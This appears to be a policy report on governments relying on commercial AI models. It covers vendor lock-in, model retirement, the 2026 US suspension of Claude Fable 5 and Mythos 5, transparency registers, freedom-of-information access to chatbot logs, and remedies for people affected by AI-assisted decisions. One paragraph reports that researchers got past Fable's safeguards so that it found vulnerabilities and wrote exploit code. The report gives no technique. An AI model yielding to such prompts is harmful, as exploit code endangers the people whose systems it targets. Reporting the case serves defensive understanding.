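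Independent testers have less reason to protect a project, but they usually have the least access. LITRG needed only the app and a One Login account to find serious errors. It could not tell whether the search or the model had caused them, or measure how often they occurred. To do both, an outside tester would need a random sample of real questions and answers with personal details removed, the passages behind each answer, and a record of which model and instructions were in use. To run its own large test, it would also need permission to send thousands of automated questions.

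Publishing test questions lets outsiders check the test, but it also lets developers train a model on them. Majithia and colleagues therefore published three sets of questions and kept a fourth private. GDS could do the same with its ideal answers, and could let an outside examiner use the private set each time GDS changes the model.

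## What happens when access ends

An agency can test a new model before switching to it, but it does not always choose when to switch, because a vendor or a government can end access to the old model, sometimes without notice.

### How an agency can lose a model

Price rises are usually the slowest way for an agency to lose access to a model, which still works but which the agency can no longer afford. An agency that paid $1 for a year of ChatGPT now pays by the token, and if heavy use exhausts its budget in June, it has in effect lost the tool until the next financial year.

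Model retirement is the most predictable reason for access to end. Developers withdraw old versions because running them ties up expensive computers. Claude Sonnet 4, the model named in GOV.UK Chat's transparency record, stopped working on Amazon Bedrock in October 2026. An agency can prepare for a retirement date but usually can't postpone it.

Access can also end because a vendor fails. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which summarises a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, points out that some leading AI companies depend on huge investment. If one collapsed, a buyer might keep the company's models running on different terms. The failure of a small integrator could cause an agency more trouble, because the integrator may hold the only copy of the prompts and the software that connects the model to the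 agency's records.

An agency's own government can ban a supplier, as President Trump did with Anthropic in February 2026. A broader national security directive on 5 June instructed US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Finally, a foreign government can order a company to cut off its customers, and it can also stop a new model from reaching them. That summer, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners, after what *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes as a request from Washington.

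### What has to be rebuilt

Switching a program to another model may take one line of code, but getting the service to work as well as before takes much longer, as the design of GOV.UK Chat shows.

The prompts would need checking first, because GDS wrote and adjusted them to suit how particular models responded. A different model asked to check a draft answer, for example, might return a sentence of explanation instead of the numbers of the broken rules. The application would then have to detect that it had no usable verdict and hold the answer back. If it treated the missing numbers as a pass, the safety check would stop working without any visible fault.

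The search would still work with a different language model but not with a different embedding model, because the numbers that two embedding models produce can't be compared. If Amazon withdrew Titan, GDS would have to convert all 700,000 or so chunks again with a new model. The conversion is cheap and quick, but checking that the right pages still rank highest, and adjusting the weights if they don't, takes skilled staff.

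Then the agency has to repeat its tests, and detecting even a one-point fall in accuracy can take 200 hours of expert marking.

Security and legal approval depend on who runs the new model. If GDS chose another model on Bedrock, Amazon would still process the data and much of the existing approval would carry over. If GDS moved to a developer's own service, it would have a new data processor and would need a new contract, a new security assessment and an updated privacy notice.

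An agency may not know everywhere it uses a model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises affected customers to check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings. An alias is a label such as "latest" that points to whichever version is newest. A program that uses one could switch to a new model on the day of its release, without anyone at the agency deciding to adopt it, and break when that model is withdrawn. The guide also advises recording when access stopped and which model replaced the old one. A public body would need that record to work out which model had given a claimant a wrong deadline.

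### Why chat licences make moving harder

An agency that builds its own application keeps the prompts, search index, tests and logs when it changes models, but one that buys only a chat product may keep very little, because the vendor wrote the standing instructions and owns the interface. Staff may have spent a year saving prompts, uploading files and building small custom assistants in the product, and a competitor's may not be able to import them.

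Testing a replacement is also harder for an agency that has only chat licences, because somebody may have to type or paste in the questions. An engineer with access to a programming interface can send 1,000 questions to two models overnight and compare the answers. The agency must also retrain its staff, and it may have no central list of what they used the old product for. Finding this out is especially difficult with Claude for Government because it keeps transcripts only on each official's computer.

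For simple tasks, though, a chat product can be easier to leave. An official who wants a letter shortened can paste it into a different chatbot. Nothing breaks automatically, and the official reads the result before using it. The custom assistants and shared files that make the product more useful over time also make it harder to leave.

### The order to stop using Claude

Trump's order of 27 February gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out Claude, but gave the rest no comparable period. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the order 27 days later. An agency that obeyed promptly could therefore have rebuilt a service on another company's model and found within a month that it had not needed to.

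The federal inventory for 2025 contains 25 entries running on Claude. If each had needed the 200-hour test described above, marking the replacements would have taken roughly 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's working time. Many of the uses were probably too small to justify such a test, but the inventory also leaves out most everyday use of chatbots.

How hard it was to switch would have depended mostly on how each agency had bought Claude. Staff using a platform that offered several companies' models could choose another, while an agency with only Claude licences had to buy a new product first. The trial period in GSA's new contract clause would not have helped much, because an agency ordered to stop using the old model immediately can't run it alongside the new one.

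### The export-control directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and Anthropic provided it only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a directive from the US Commerce Department to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Export controls usually restrict what leaves a country, but under US rules, letting a foreign national in the United States use controlled technology can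 also count as an export.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Checking is even harder when a customer's software sends the requests, since each request normally carries a key that identifies the customer's account but not the nationality of the person who typed the question. A US agency with an entirely American workforce therefore lost access too.

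The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found in tests that older, less capable models could do the same. It objected that such a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a commercial model, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique. This suggests that officials did not think the flaw required a lasting ban.

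All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8. Access to the two new ones returned in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The directive arrives, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a limited group of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
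| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services |

The group approved on 26 June contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). So some US agencies got a model back while allied governments were still waiting. Cloud customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft also had no fixed date for Fable's return, since Anthropic promised only to restore it there "as quickly as possible".

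Fable 5 also returned with a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. When the filter blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, an older model. An agency that had tested Fable 5 on coding tasks before the suspension would have needed to test it again, because Opus 4.8 would now answer some of its requests.

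### What other governments lost

The European Union's loss of access to Mythos was the clearest documented case. Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiations, and Chatham House reports that the EU lost it within days. The delay mattered for security work because Mythos can help defenders find weaknesses in their own systems, but the EU had barely had time to build anything on the model.

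Most other customers were in a similar position. Forrester's *Total Recall* judged that the suspension probably caused little damage because few organisations had connected the models to their products. Public services also tend to adopt models slowly. GOV.UK Chat used Claude Sonnet 4 when GDS last named its model, and the directive did not affect Sonnet 4. That model's ordinary retirement four months later would have caused GDS more work, though with much more warning.

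An order covering every Claude model would have been far more serious, but it seems much less likely because the US government's stated concern was the newest models' ability to help with cyberattacks. Still, the episode showed that Washington could cut off allied governments' access to a commercial model without notice. In July, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited the restrictions as evidence that Britain cannot rely on its allies for technology, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. The British government maintains that it can have enough leverage over its partners without owning every layer of the technology. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, warned that leverage might not be enough and that partners could cut off access at their whim unless the government had a realistic plan.

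Britain would have to replace most of the AI tools covered by a recent Cabinet Office disclosure if it lost access to US models. Computer Weekly reported on 5 November 2026 that ten of the eleven tools relied on such models, according to the Cabinet Office's answer to an information request. The Cabinet Office withheld its plans for continuing without them. The count does not measure how serious a loss would be, which depends on what the tools do and whether the ten rely on one company or several. Losing a tool that tidies meeting notes matters less than losing one that supports a public service. It is reasonable to keep the details of a continuity plan secret because an attacker could use them, but there is less reason to withhold the date of the last test and how long the switch took.

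### Buying, building and keeping a way back

Governments that want to reduce this risk can buy from more suppliers, build or run models themselves, or combine the two. The main options have different costs:

| Remedy | Money | Quality | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers behind one interface | Low if the agency pays by use, higher with flat licences | Close to the best available, if the agency tests each model | A few people to maintain prompts and tests for each model |
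| Open-weight model on the agency's own computers | High fixed cost, low cost per extra question | Usually somewhat behind the best commercial models | Engineers to run and secure it day and night |
| National model | Highest, and it recurs with each new generation | Uncertain, possibly better in local languages | A large research team as well as operators |
| Tested fallback without AI | Low to prepare, high during a long outage | Slower, but familiar and well understood | Enough trained people to take over the work |

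A shared interface, such as Bedrock or GSA's USAi, lets an agency redirect requests to another model when one fails. Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down at once for only about 53 minutes a year. But failures caused by governments are often related. A single US order could cover both suppliers, as well as the interface if an American company owns it. *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026) reports that nearly every public body in Britain depends on the big American cloud companies.

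An open-weight model avoids much of this problem, provided the agency runs it on computers it controls. The developer cannot switch off or retire a downloaded copy. The cost per question depends heavily on how much people use it. If a server powerful enough for a large model rents for $20 an hour, two of them, in case one fails, would cost about $350,000 a year. GOV.UK Chat received around 300 questions a day in its first seven weeks. At that rate, it would receive about 110,000 a year, and the servers would cost more than $3 per question. If a commercial model cost 3 cents per question, the same traffic would cost about $3,300 a year. The servers would become cheaper only above roughly 12 million questions a year, before counting staff, and round-the-clock cover takes at least five people. One department could rarely justify this cost for a single chatbot, but many departments sharing the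 same servers might.

Quality is less of an obstacle to switching to an open model than it used to be. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, finds that open models have come much closer to the leading closed ones, but that the evidence for precise estimates of the gap is doubtful. A service that answers from supplied guidance may not need the newest model.

Politics could still limit the use of open models. The most popular ones are Chinese, and according to the University of Surrey summary, the United States has reportedly considered restricting their use at home. If it persuaded its allies to do the same, it would control both Britain's main supply and its fallback. Officials might then not be allowed to use a model they had already downloaded, even though it would still work.

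Several countries are trying to develop their own models. RUSI lists Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, and a planned British "fully sovereign frontier AI model" from a group that includes the defence companies BAE Systems and Babcock. Singapore's national programme uses a cheaper approach, building on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The programme still depends on Alibaba for future versions of the base model, but it can keep the version it has.

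Woodward and Rogoyski think it is nearly impossible for Britain to compete directly with the United States and China. They recommend running leading foreign models on local computers instead. Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon shows that this is technically possible, because Anthropic can't switch off the copy of Claude it has handed over. Britain would need a developer willing to hand over its most valuable asset, and probably permission from the US government. An export order could also stop updates, leaving Britain with a model that still worked but gradually fell behind newer ones.

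They also want governments to negotiate guarantees of access with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. This makes sense because a company generally can't promise to disobey its own government. But a guarantee from an administration that imposed and lifted controls within three weeks might not be very reliable in a crisis. Their more modest proposal is to include the loss of AI access in national risk registers and purchasing terms. An agency can change its purchasing terms at its next renewal.

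For many services, the best first step is a fallback that needs no language model. GOV.UK Chat could show ordinary search results, because the guidance it relies on is already on the website. Other services would need staff to answer enquiries. If an assistant handled 2,000 enquiries a day and each took staff eight minutes, replacing it would require about 38 people working seven hours a day. An agency that had already cut those jobs could not refill them for a 19-day outage like June's.

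An agency can test its fallback by switching off the main model on a quiet afternoon. It would learn how long the change takes, whether the second model passes the important test questions, and how many more people phone the agency. The test might also reveal a forgotten program that still calls the main model.

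## What the public can find out

People outside government need to know that an agency uses a model, and preferably which one, before they can judge its contract, test results or plans for an outage. Governments publish some of this information in registers and inventories. For the rest, people usually have to make a request under a freedom-of-information (FOI) law. One such request produced the Cabinet Office's list of tools relying on American models.

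### Britain's transparency records

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a form that a public body fills in for each tool and publishes on GOV.UK. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* has two tiers, a short description for general readers and a longer one for specialists. The second tier covers who owns and supplies the tool, how staff or the public use it, which model and data it relies on, and what risks the team has assessed.

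The UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) began as a voluntary scheme in 2022. Ministers made it compulsory for central government in February 2024, through a policy rather than an act of Parliament. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for any tool, from the pilot stage onwards, that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect people. This covers a chatbot on a government website and a model that summarises the public's responses to a consultation.

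The policy does not require records for most everyday uses of commercial models, such as a civil servant summarising a meeting with Copilot or an internal chatbot for IT support. This keeps the paperwork manageable, but it is hard to decide which uses need a record when one general product does many jobs. Staff could use the same Copilot licence to summarise both a meeting and a benefit claimant's letter.

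Departments can also withhold details. Under the policy, they should publish whatever they would release in response to an FOI request for the full record. If a detail is sensitive, they should normally describe it more broadly or mark the field as exempt. They should withhold the whole record only in rare cases, such as when even the tool's existence is secret.

By 23 November 2026 the government had published 157 records of algorithmic tools. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) explains that each organisation identifies its own tools, so it is hard to say how complete the records are. Teams face some financial pressure to comply, because they must explain how they will meet the commitment when they seek approval for higher-risk spending. But answering "no" does not lead to automatic rejection, according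 to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025).

ADM+S Centre's *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* cites a Guardian report from late 2024 that many British departments had failed to list their AI. It adds that many high-risk systems identified by civil society groups were still missing when it was published. Police forces and councils don't have to make submissions. When someone asked for every police submission, DSIT's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* listed two.

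The government can't fill these gaps from its own records. In a November 2026 answer to parliamentary written question 44419, a minister said that the government does not centrally track which models departments use. It is planning a repository, which would be most useful if it included exact model versions and the internal tools that the ATRS leaves out.

Until then, anyone who wants to know where government uses a particular model has to ask one department at a time, and the answers may not fully cover the questions. On 24 November the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether the Foreign Office uses any open-weight model from a developer based in China. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *China* (2026), that it does not make Chinese open-weight generative models available to staff on its cloud platforms. That does not rule out the possibility that a supplier has built such a model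 into a product the department buys. The Foreign Office may not know, since the company with that information could be two steps down the supply chain.

The Ministry of Defence also does not centrally track AI use in policy documents (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). Thomas reports that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify information that AI generates.

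Published records can also go out of date. GDS published the record for GOV.UK Chat on 7 October 2025, during a four-week test limited to 2,000 users, and wrote that it would then remove access. A copy stored on 9 June 2026 still contained that description, although by then GDS had been offering the chatbot to the app's users for more than two months. Anyone who relied on the record in June would have concluded the service had closed months earlier. Unless GDS has updated it since, the record also lists a retired version of Claude.

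### Registers in other countries

The US inventory is much larger than Britain's collection, mainly because it includes internal uses and projects that agencies have not yet deployed. Some of its 3,611 entries name a product such as Claude, but fewer than half give any details about the developer.

Canada published its first federal register of AI uses in November 2025. Each entry gives the system's purpose and shows whether the government built it or a vendor supplied it (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries and finds that Microsoft is the most common vendor, with 46 systems. The fields it lists do not include the underlying model, so a reader may learn that a department bought a chatbot from Microsoft but not which model or version it runs on.

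Only 42 of more than 200 Canadian federal bodies appear in the register. Some of the others may use no AI, but readers cannot tell from the register which those are and which bodies haven't reported. About a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses, and others give only phrases such as "data from SharePoint", which says where the data is stored but not what it contains. The Government of Canada (2025) warns that not all entries are complete, because it gathered the information at different times and by different methods.

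Das and colleagues argue that the register presents AI as reliable equipment and leaves out the people around it. Entries rarely explain how officials learn to interpret a system's output or what they do when the output is wrong. One tool checks identity documents for people applying for a social insurance number. Its entry describes near-real-time checks "when certain criteria are met" but does not mention that a blurred photograph or a new kind of forgery could defeat it. The researchers studied only the entries, so they can't tell whether departments train their staff badly or just don't describe the training. Either way, someone who wants to challenge a decision can't find out from the register how much the official relied on the system.

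The next version of Canada's AI register should be better, because under the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* it is supposed to cover how a model was trained, how the department checks quality and bias, and how it measures success. The government consulted the public between January and March 2026 and set an end-of-year deadline for this second version. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, law professor Teresa Scassa recommends a dashboard for general readers, like the Dutch one, and a dataset that researchers can download.

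The Dutch register has fields for the supplier and a technical description, but no separate field for the model. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that central government bodies had registered only about 5% of the AI systems they reported to the auditors. The AI Act's EU database will cover high-risk systems across all member states once the Act's delayed rules for those systems apply. Each entry will name the system and its provider, but the Act does not require it to identify another company's model inside the system. Police, migration and border systems will go in a section that the public can't see.

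| | Names the vendor | Names the model | What is known of its completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK records | Yes | Yes, in a separate field | 157 records, but departments identify their own tools |
| US inventory | In some entries | In some entries | Excludes defence and intelligence, and agencies can declare common uses in bulk |
| Canadian register | Yes, for systems from vendors | No separate field | 42 of more than 200 bodies |
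| Dutch register | Yes, for systems from vendors | No separate field | About 5% of reported AI systems in 2024 |
| EU database | Yes | Not required | High-risk systems only, with some entries secret |

Britain has the best disclosure form but one of the smallest collections of completed ones. This is partly because a long form takes more work, which gives departments more reason to avoid it. But the most useful extra field, the model's name, takes only one line to fill in.

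### When a prompt is a public record

Registers describe tools, but they don't show what officials do with them. For that, people have requested the conversations themselves.

In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act covers recorded information that a public authority holds, with exemptions. In its guidance *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the Act, applies this to chatbots. If staff use AI for work, the Act covers both their prompts and the text the AI generates. If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search it when a request covers them. An authority can't withhold an AI's answer because it is wrong, though it should tell the requester about any doubts.

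On 14 January 2025, someone asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for a full export of the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had spoken publicly about using ChatGPT in his job, and the requester argued that the history was government information even if Kyle owned the account. DSIT's *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) records the department's refusal. According to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*, the department said the history included personal prompts and responses.

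New Scientist magazine then asked only for what Kyle had written and received in his official capacity, and this time the department agreed. DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) lists the second request as received on 11 February, the day of the refusal, and answered on 11 March, the last day the law allowed. Kyle had asked ChatGPT why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience, and what "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant.

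None of this was scandalous, but it showed how a minister was getting advice. Later requesters could also copy the narrower wording, because it separated official business from private life regardless of who owned the account. One data expert told New Scientist that the release could set a precedent across government. It does not legally bind other departments, so the regulator's guidance is probably more useful to someone whose request a department resists.

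Washington State's law is broader, defining a public record as any writing about the conduct of government that an agency has "prepared, owned, used, or retained" (JD Supra, *Navigating the Digital Tide*). In *Belenski v. Jefferson County* (2015), a state appeals court held that even automatic logs of the websites an agency's computers visited were public records. MRSC, a non-profit that advises the state's local governments, concludes from this that prompts are most likely public records too.

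Reporters used that law to ask nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) describes what Bellingham and Everett released. Bellingham's mayor sent the state a letter supporting a grant for the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe, and about half the letter's sentences fully or partly matched ChatGPT's text. Everett's mayor sent a member of Congress a letter about police drones, and ChatGPT had written all of it from a three-sentence prompt. None of the documents the reporters reviewed disclosed the use of AI, although both the state's guidance and Everett's called for labels.

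The logs also showed staff catching mistakes, which a reader of the finished documents could not have seen. When an Everett employee asked ChatGPT to find the themes in public comments on a city plan, it grouped 29 of them and reported significant concern about the pace of development. The employee replied that those comments seemed to support more housing. This is some evidence that human review can work, although logs show only the errors somebody noticed or a reporter could check later. According to Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed*, a later story about a Bellingham employee who had allegedly used ChatGPT to favour one vendor for a city contract led to an investigation.

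The two cities were unusually quick. Seattle was releasing its logs in instalments, and InvestigateWest's *Broken Records* found that some kinds of record could take months in Washington's largest cities. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that full-time FOI staff at 25 large US federal departments and agencies fell by 16% in a year, while their backlogs grew by 27%.

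AI may be adding to the delays. British officials told the regulator, the ICO, that people now use chatbots to write requests, which can be long and repetitive and cite invented case law. The ICO advises officials to answer valid requests even if a chatbot wrote them, and to help people narrow their requests, but says officials may refuse the most burdensome (*New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests*, 2026).

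### Logs that nobody kept

The Washington request produced no chats from elected officials. Kim Lund, Bellingham's mayor, told Sanford that she had used ChatGPT and Claude for work but had not been logged in, so the chats weren't saved. Lund considered them "transitory" and said she now makes sure to log in.

She may have been right about the law. Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) states clearly that any exchange about public business is a public record, but how long an agency must keep it depends on a retention schedule, which sets a period for each type of record. According to the Washington Public Ports Association, the schedule for local governments does not mention chatbot logs, but they resemble types with "minimal retention value", such as data entry inputs. An agency could therefore lawfully delete a log within days if nobody had requested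 it.

That seems reasonable for a prompt that fixes a spreadsheet, but less so for one that asks a model to compare bids or draft the reasons for refusing a permit, because the prompt may be the only evidence of how the official reached a view. A schedule could tie the retention period to the task, so that officials keep a prompt used in a permit decision for as long as the rest of the permit file. The ICO similarly recommends that authorities move official information from the AI tool into their own records system.

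Who holds the log affects what a requester can get. In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act covers information that another organisation holds on an authority's behalf, so it covers the questions that GOV.UK Chat stores on Amazon's computers, apart from personal data. It is less clear whether a requester could get a developer's misuse logs, because the developer keeps them for its own safety purposes and an agency could argue that it neither holds nor controls them.

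Once the last copy of a record is gone, the law generally doesn't require anyone to recreate it. In Britain, deleting information to defeat a request for it is a crime, but only if the request has already arrived. Strong privacy terms can therefore work against public access. If an agency buys zero data retention and keeps no log of its own, it protects its prompts from the vendor and foreign courts, but also keeps them from its own citizens. The agency can avoid this by keeping its own log and limiting who can read it.

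Scattered records can be hard for the public to obtain. A British central government department may refuse a request that would take more than 24 hours of staff time, or £600 at £25 an hour. Suppose 2,000 officials use a tool that, like Claude for Government, stores transcripts only on each person's computer. At five minutes per computer, a search would take about 167 hours, so the department could refuse. If the transcripts were in one central log, the search might take an afternoon, which is within the limit.

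A search can also miss the relevant device. *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT*, the Scottish Government's response to a request for ministers' ChatGPT data, reported no logged visits to ChatGPT from ministers' government-managed devices in the period covered. The government keeps those access logs for only six months, and they would not show what a minister did on a personal phone.

### Trade secrets

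Even when an agency has the information, a company may object to its release. Britain's Act exempts trade secrets and information that would harm someone's commercial interests, but the authority must also weigh the public interest in disclosure. American federal law has no such balancing test for confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The company need not show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. GSA's March draft included a contract term that would have barred the government from releasing a vendor's confidential documents, and a term like that could supply the assurance of privacy.

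Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. An integrator that rents its model from a developer may own little except its prompts and the software that finds relevant documents. If an agency published those, a competitor could copy most of the product in a week. Vendors may also tell an agency more about a model's faults if they trust it to keep the details private. Some secrecy also protects the public, because a fraudster who knew which claims a system flags could write one that it would miss.

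These reasons don't apply to basic facts. A competitor can't rebuild a product from the name of the model, the dates of its updates or its error rate. The British policy argues that applying the commercial exemption too broadly would defeat the purpose of transparency records, and that companies selling tools for use on the public should accept the openness expected of government. It notes that the standard requires little more technical detail than developers often publish about their models. It advises agencies to make this clear when they invite bids, which is sensible because a vendor that has already won the contract has much less reason to agree.

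GOV.UK Chat shows that an agency can publish some information about an AI system while withholding the rest. GDS has published its model's exact version and much of its code but kept the rules for checking answers private, and it has reported no harm from doing so. However, GDS wrote that code itself. An agency that buys a finished product may not have such information, and if it never asked for the documents, it can't release them even where trade-secret law would allow it. Brauneis and Goodman often found that agencies lacked the information when they requested records about prediction algorithms.

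### What a useful record contains

Someone who received a wrong answer in April needs to know which model was in use then, who ran it and how often it was wrong at the time. A researcher comparing services needs the same facts about each one, in the same format. The table compares GOV.UK Chat's record, as of June 2026, with nine fields that would provide this information.

| Field | What the record contains | Result |
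|---|---|---|
| Owner and contact | A job title and an email address | Good |
| Exact model version | Full identifiers for Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's embedding model | Good in October 2025, unconfirmed for later dates |
| Every company and its role | Anthropic in the supplier field, Amazon and Google only in the technical text | Fair |
| Purchase route and price | "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle", with no price or link to a contract | Poor |
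| Current status and scale | A four-week test with at most 2,000 users | Wrong |
| Error rate, with date and method | A description of the methods, with no results | Missing |
| Data kept, and who can read it | Questions and answers for 12 months, open to approved members of the AI team | Good |
| Impact assessments | Three, completed in September 2025, with no links | Fair |
| History of changes | The publication date only | Missing |

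The record gives good detail on the system's design but little on its results. The Government Digital Service says the current version is "beating industry standards", without naming a standard or giving a score. It also mentions a detailed paper on how it filters personal data out of GOV.UK pages and an analysis of how well the filter works, but links to neither. The entry on purchasing is the most puzzling, because a "Joint Innovation Vehicle" is not an ordinary type of procurement and the Service does not explain whether other companies could compete or what the government paid.

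A member of the public could request some of the missing material under FOI. The record mentions performance estimates that the team produces for internal use, so GDS very probably holds accuracy figures. GDS might refuse on the grounds that it plans to publish them later, but it would then have to weigh the public interest in releasing them now.

The public should not have to request other fields. GDS's application has to specify a model each time it sends a question to Bedrock, so GDS could automatically publish the model's identifier and the date of every change.

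## What an affected person can do

A public register can show that an agency uses a model, but not whether the model affected a particular person's case. Suppose a man applies for a disability payment. A caseworker reads a language model's summary of his medical file and refuses the claim. The refusal letter does not mention AI, but it leaves out a long hospital stay, and he suspects that software missed it.

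He may have up to seven steps open to him, and each needs different evidence:

| Step | Evidence he needs | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that staff used a model | A notice, or a record of the tools staff used on his file | Agency |
| Get reasons | The prompt, the summary and the caseworker's notes | Agency, if it kept them |
| Reach a human | What the reviewer read and had power to change | Agency |
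| Correct data | The original medical records | The man, his doctor and the agency |
| Appeal | The refusal letter and medical evidence | Mostly the man |
| Complain to an ombudsman or regulator | Letters, dates and the agency's reply | The man and the agency |
| Go to court | Logs, error rates and how the tool works | Agency for the logs, vendor for the model |

### Learning that staff used a model

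The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in 2023, requires federal departments to give affected people notice in plain language before an automated system makes all or part of a decision. Only systems at the lowest of four impact levels are exempt. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules cover a tool that only gives an officer a summary, score or recommendation, even in a pilot if it affects real clients. The directive does not cover some bodies, including the Canada Revenue Agency.

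US federal agencies have no comparable general duty. Memo M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI: testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a route to human review or appeal, and a way for the public to give feedback. It does not keep the 2024 memo's requirement that agencies notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them.

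In Britain and the EU, the man can ask the agency for a copy of his personal data. If the agency kept the summary, the copy should include it, even if the law doesn't treat AI as having made the decision. A freedom-of-information request is more useful for general facts about the tool.

### Getting reasons

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A person subject to such a decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that this information must explain the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. A company that claims trade secrets must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

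Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) explains that this right can apply where the GDPR's rule on automated decisions does not, but only if the system is high-risk. It could therefore help the man even though a caseworker made the decision. Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but because the high-risk rules have been delayed, he probably can't make effective use of it until December 2027.

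Britain has loosened its version of the GDPR. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets organisations make solely automated decisions more freely, provided that people can get information about the decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The regulator, the ICO, describes this as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026). The changes took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026). Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as medical records.

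An agency's duty to inform people requires more than repeating its privacy notice. Draft guidance in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls for an explanation of which factors affected the particular person, and for systems that keep an audit trail. Giving that explanation is difficult when the agency has used a language model. If an official asked the model why it left out a person's hospital stay, the reply would be newly generated text rather than a record of what happened. The saved prompt is better evidence, because it shows whether the model received the hospital records.

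### Reaching a human

The British safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in a significant decision. The agency would point out that a caseworker refused the claim. But the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says a human reviewer should have the training and authority to change the outcome, and should consider the relevant data before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough. If the caseworker read only the summary, their involvement might fail this test, and the man would then have the right to a proper review. But the agency holds the records that would show whether the caseworker opened the full file.

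The guidance was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Courts will have to take the ICO's planned code on AI into account once it is final.

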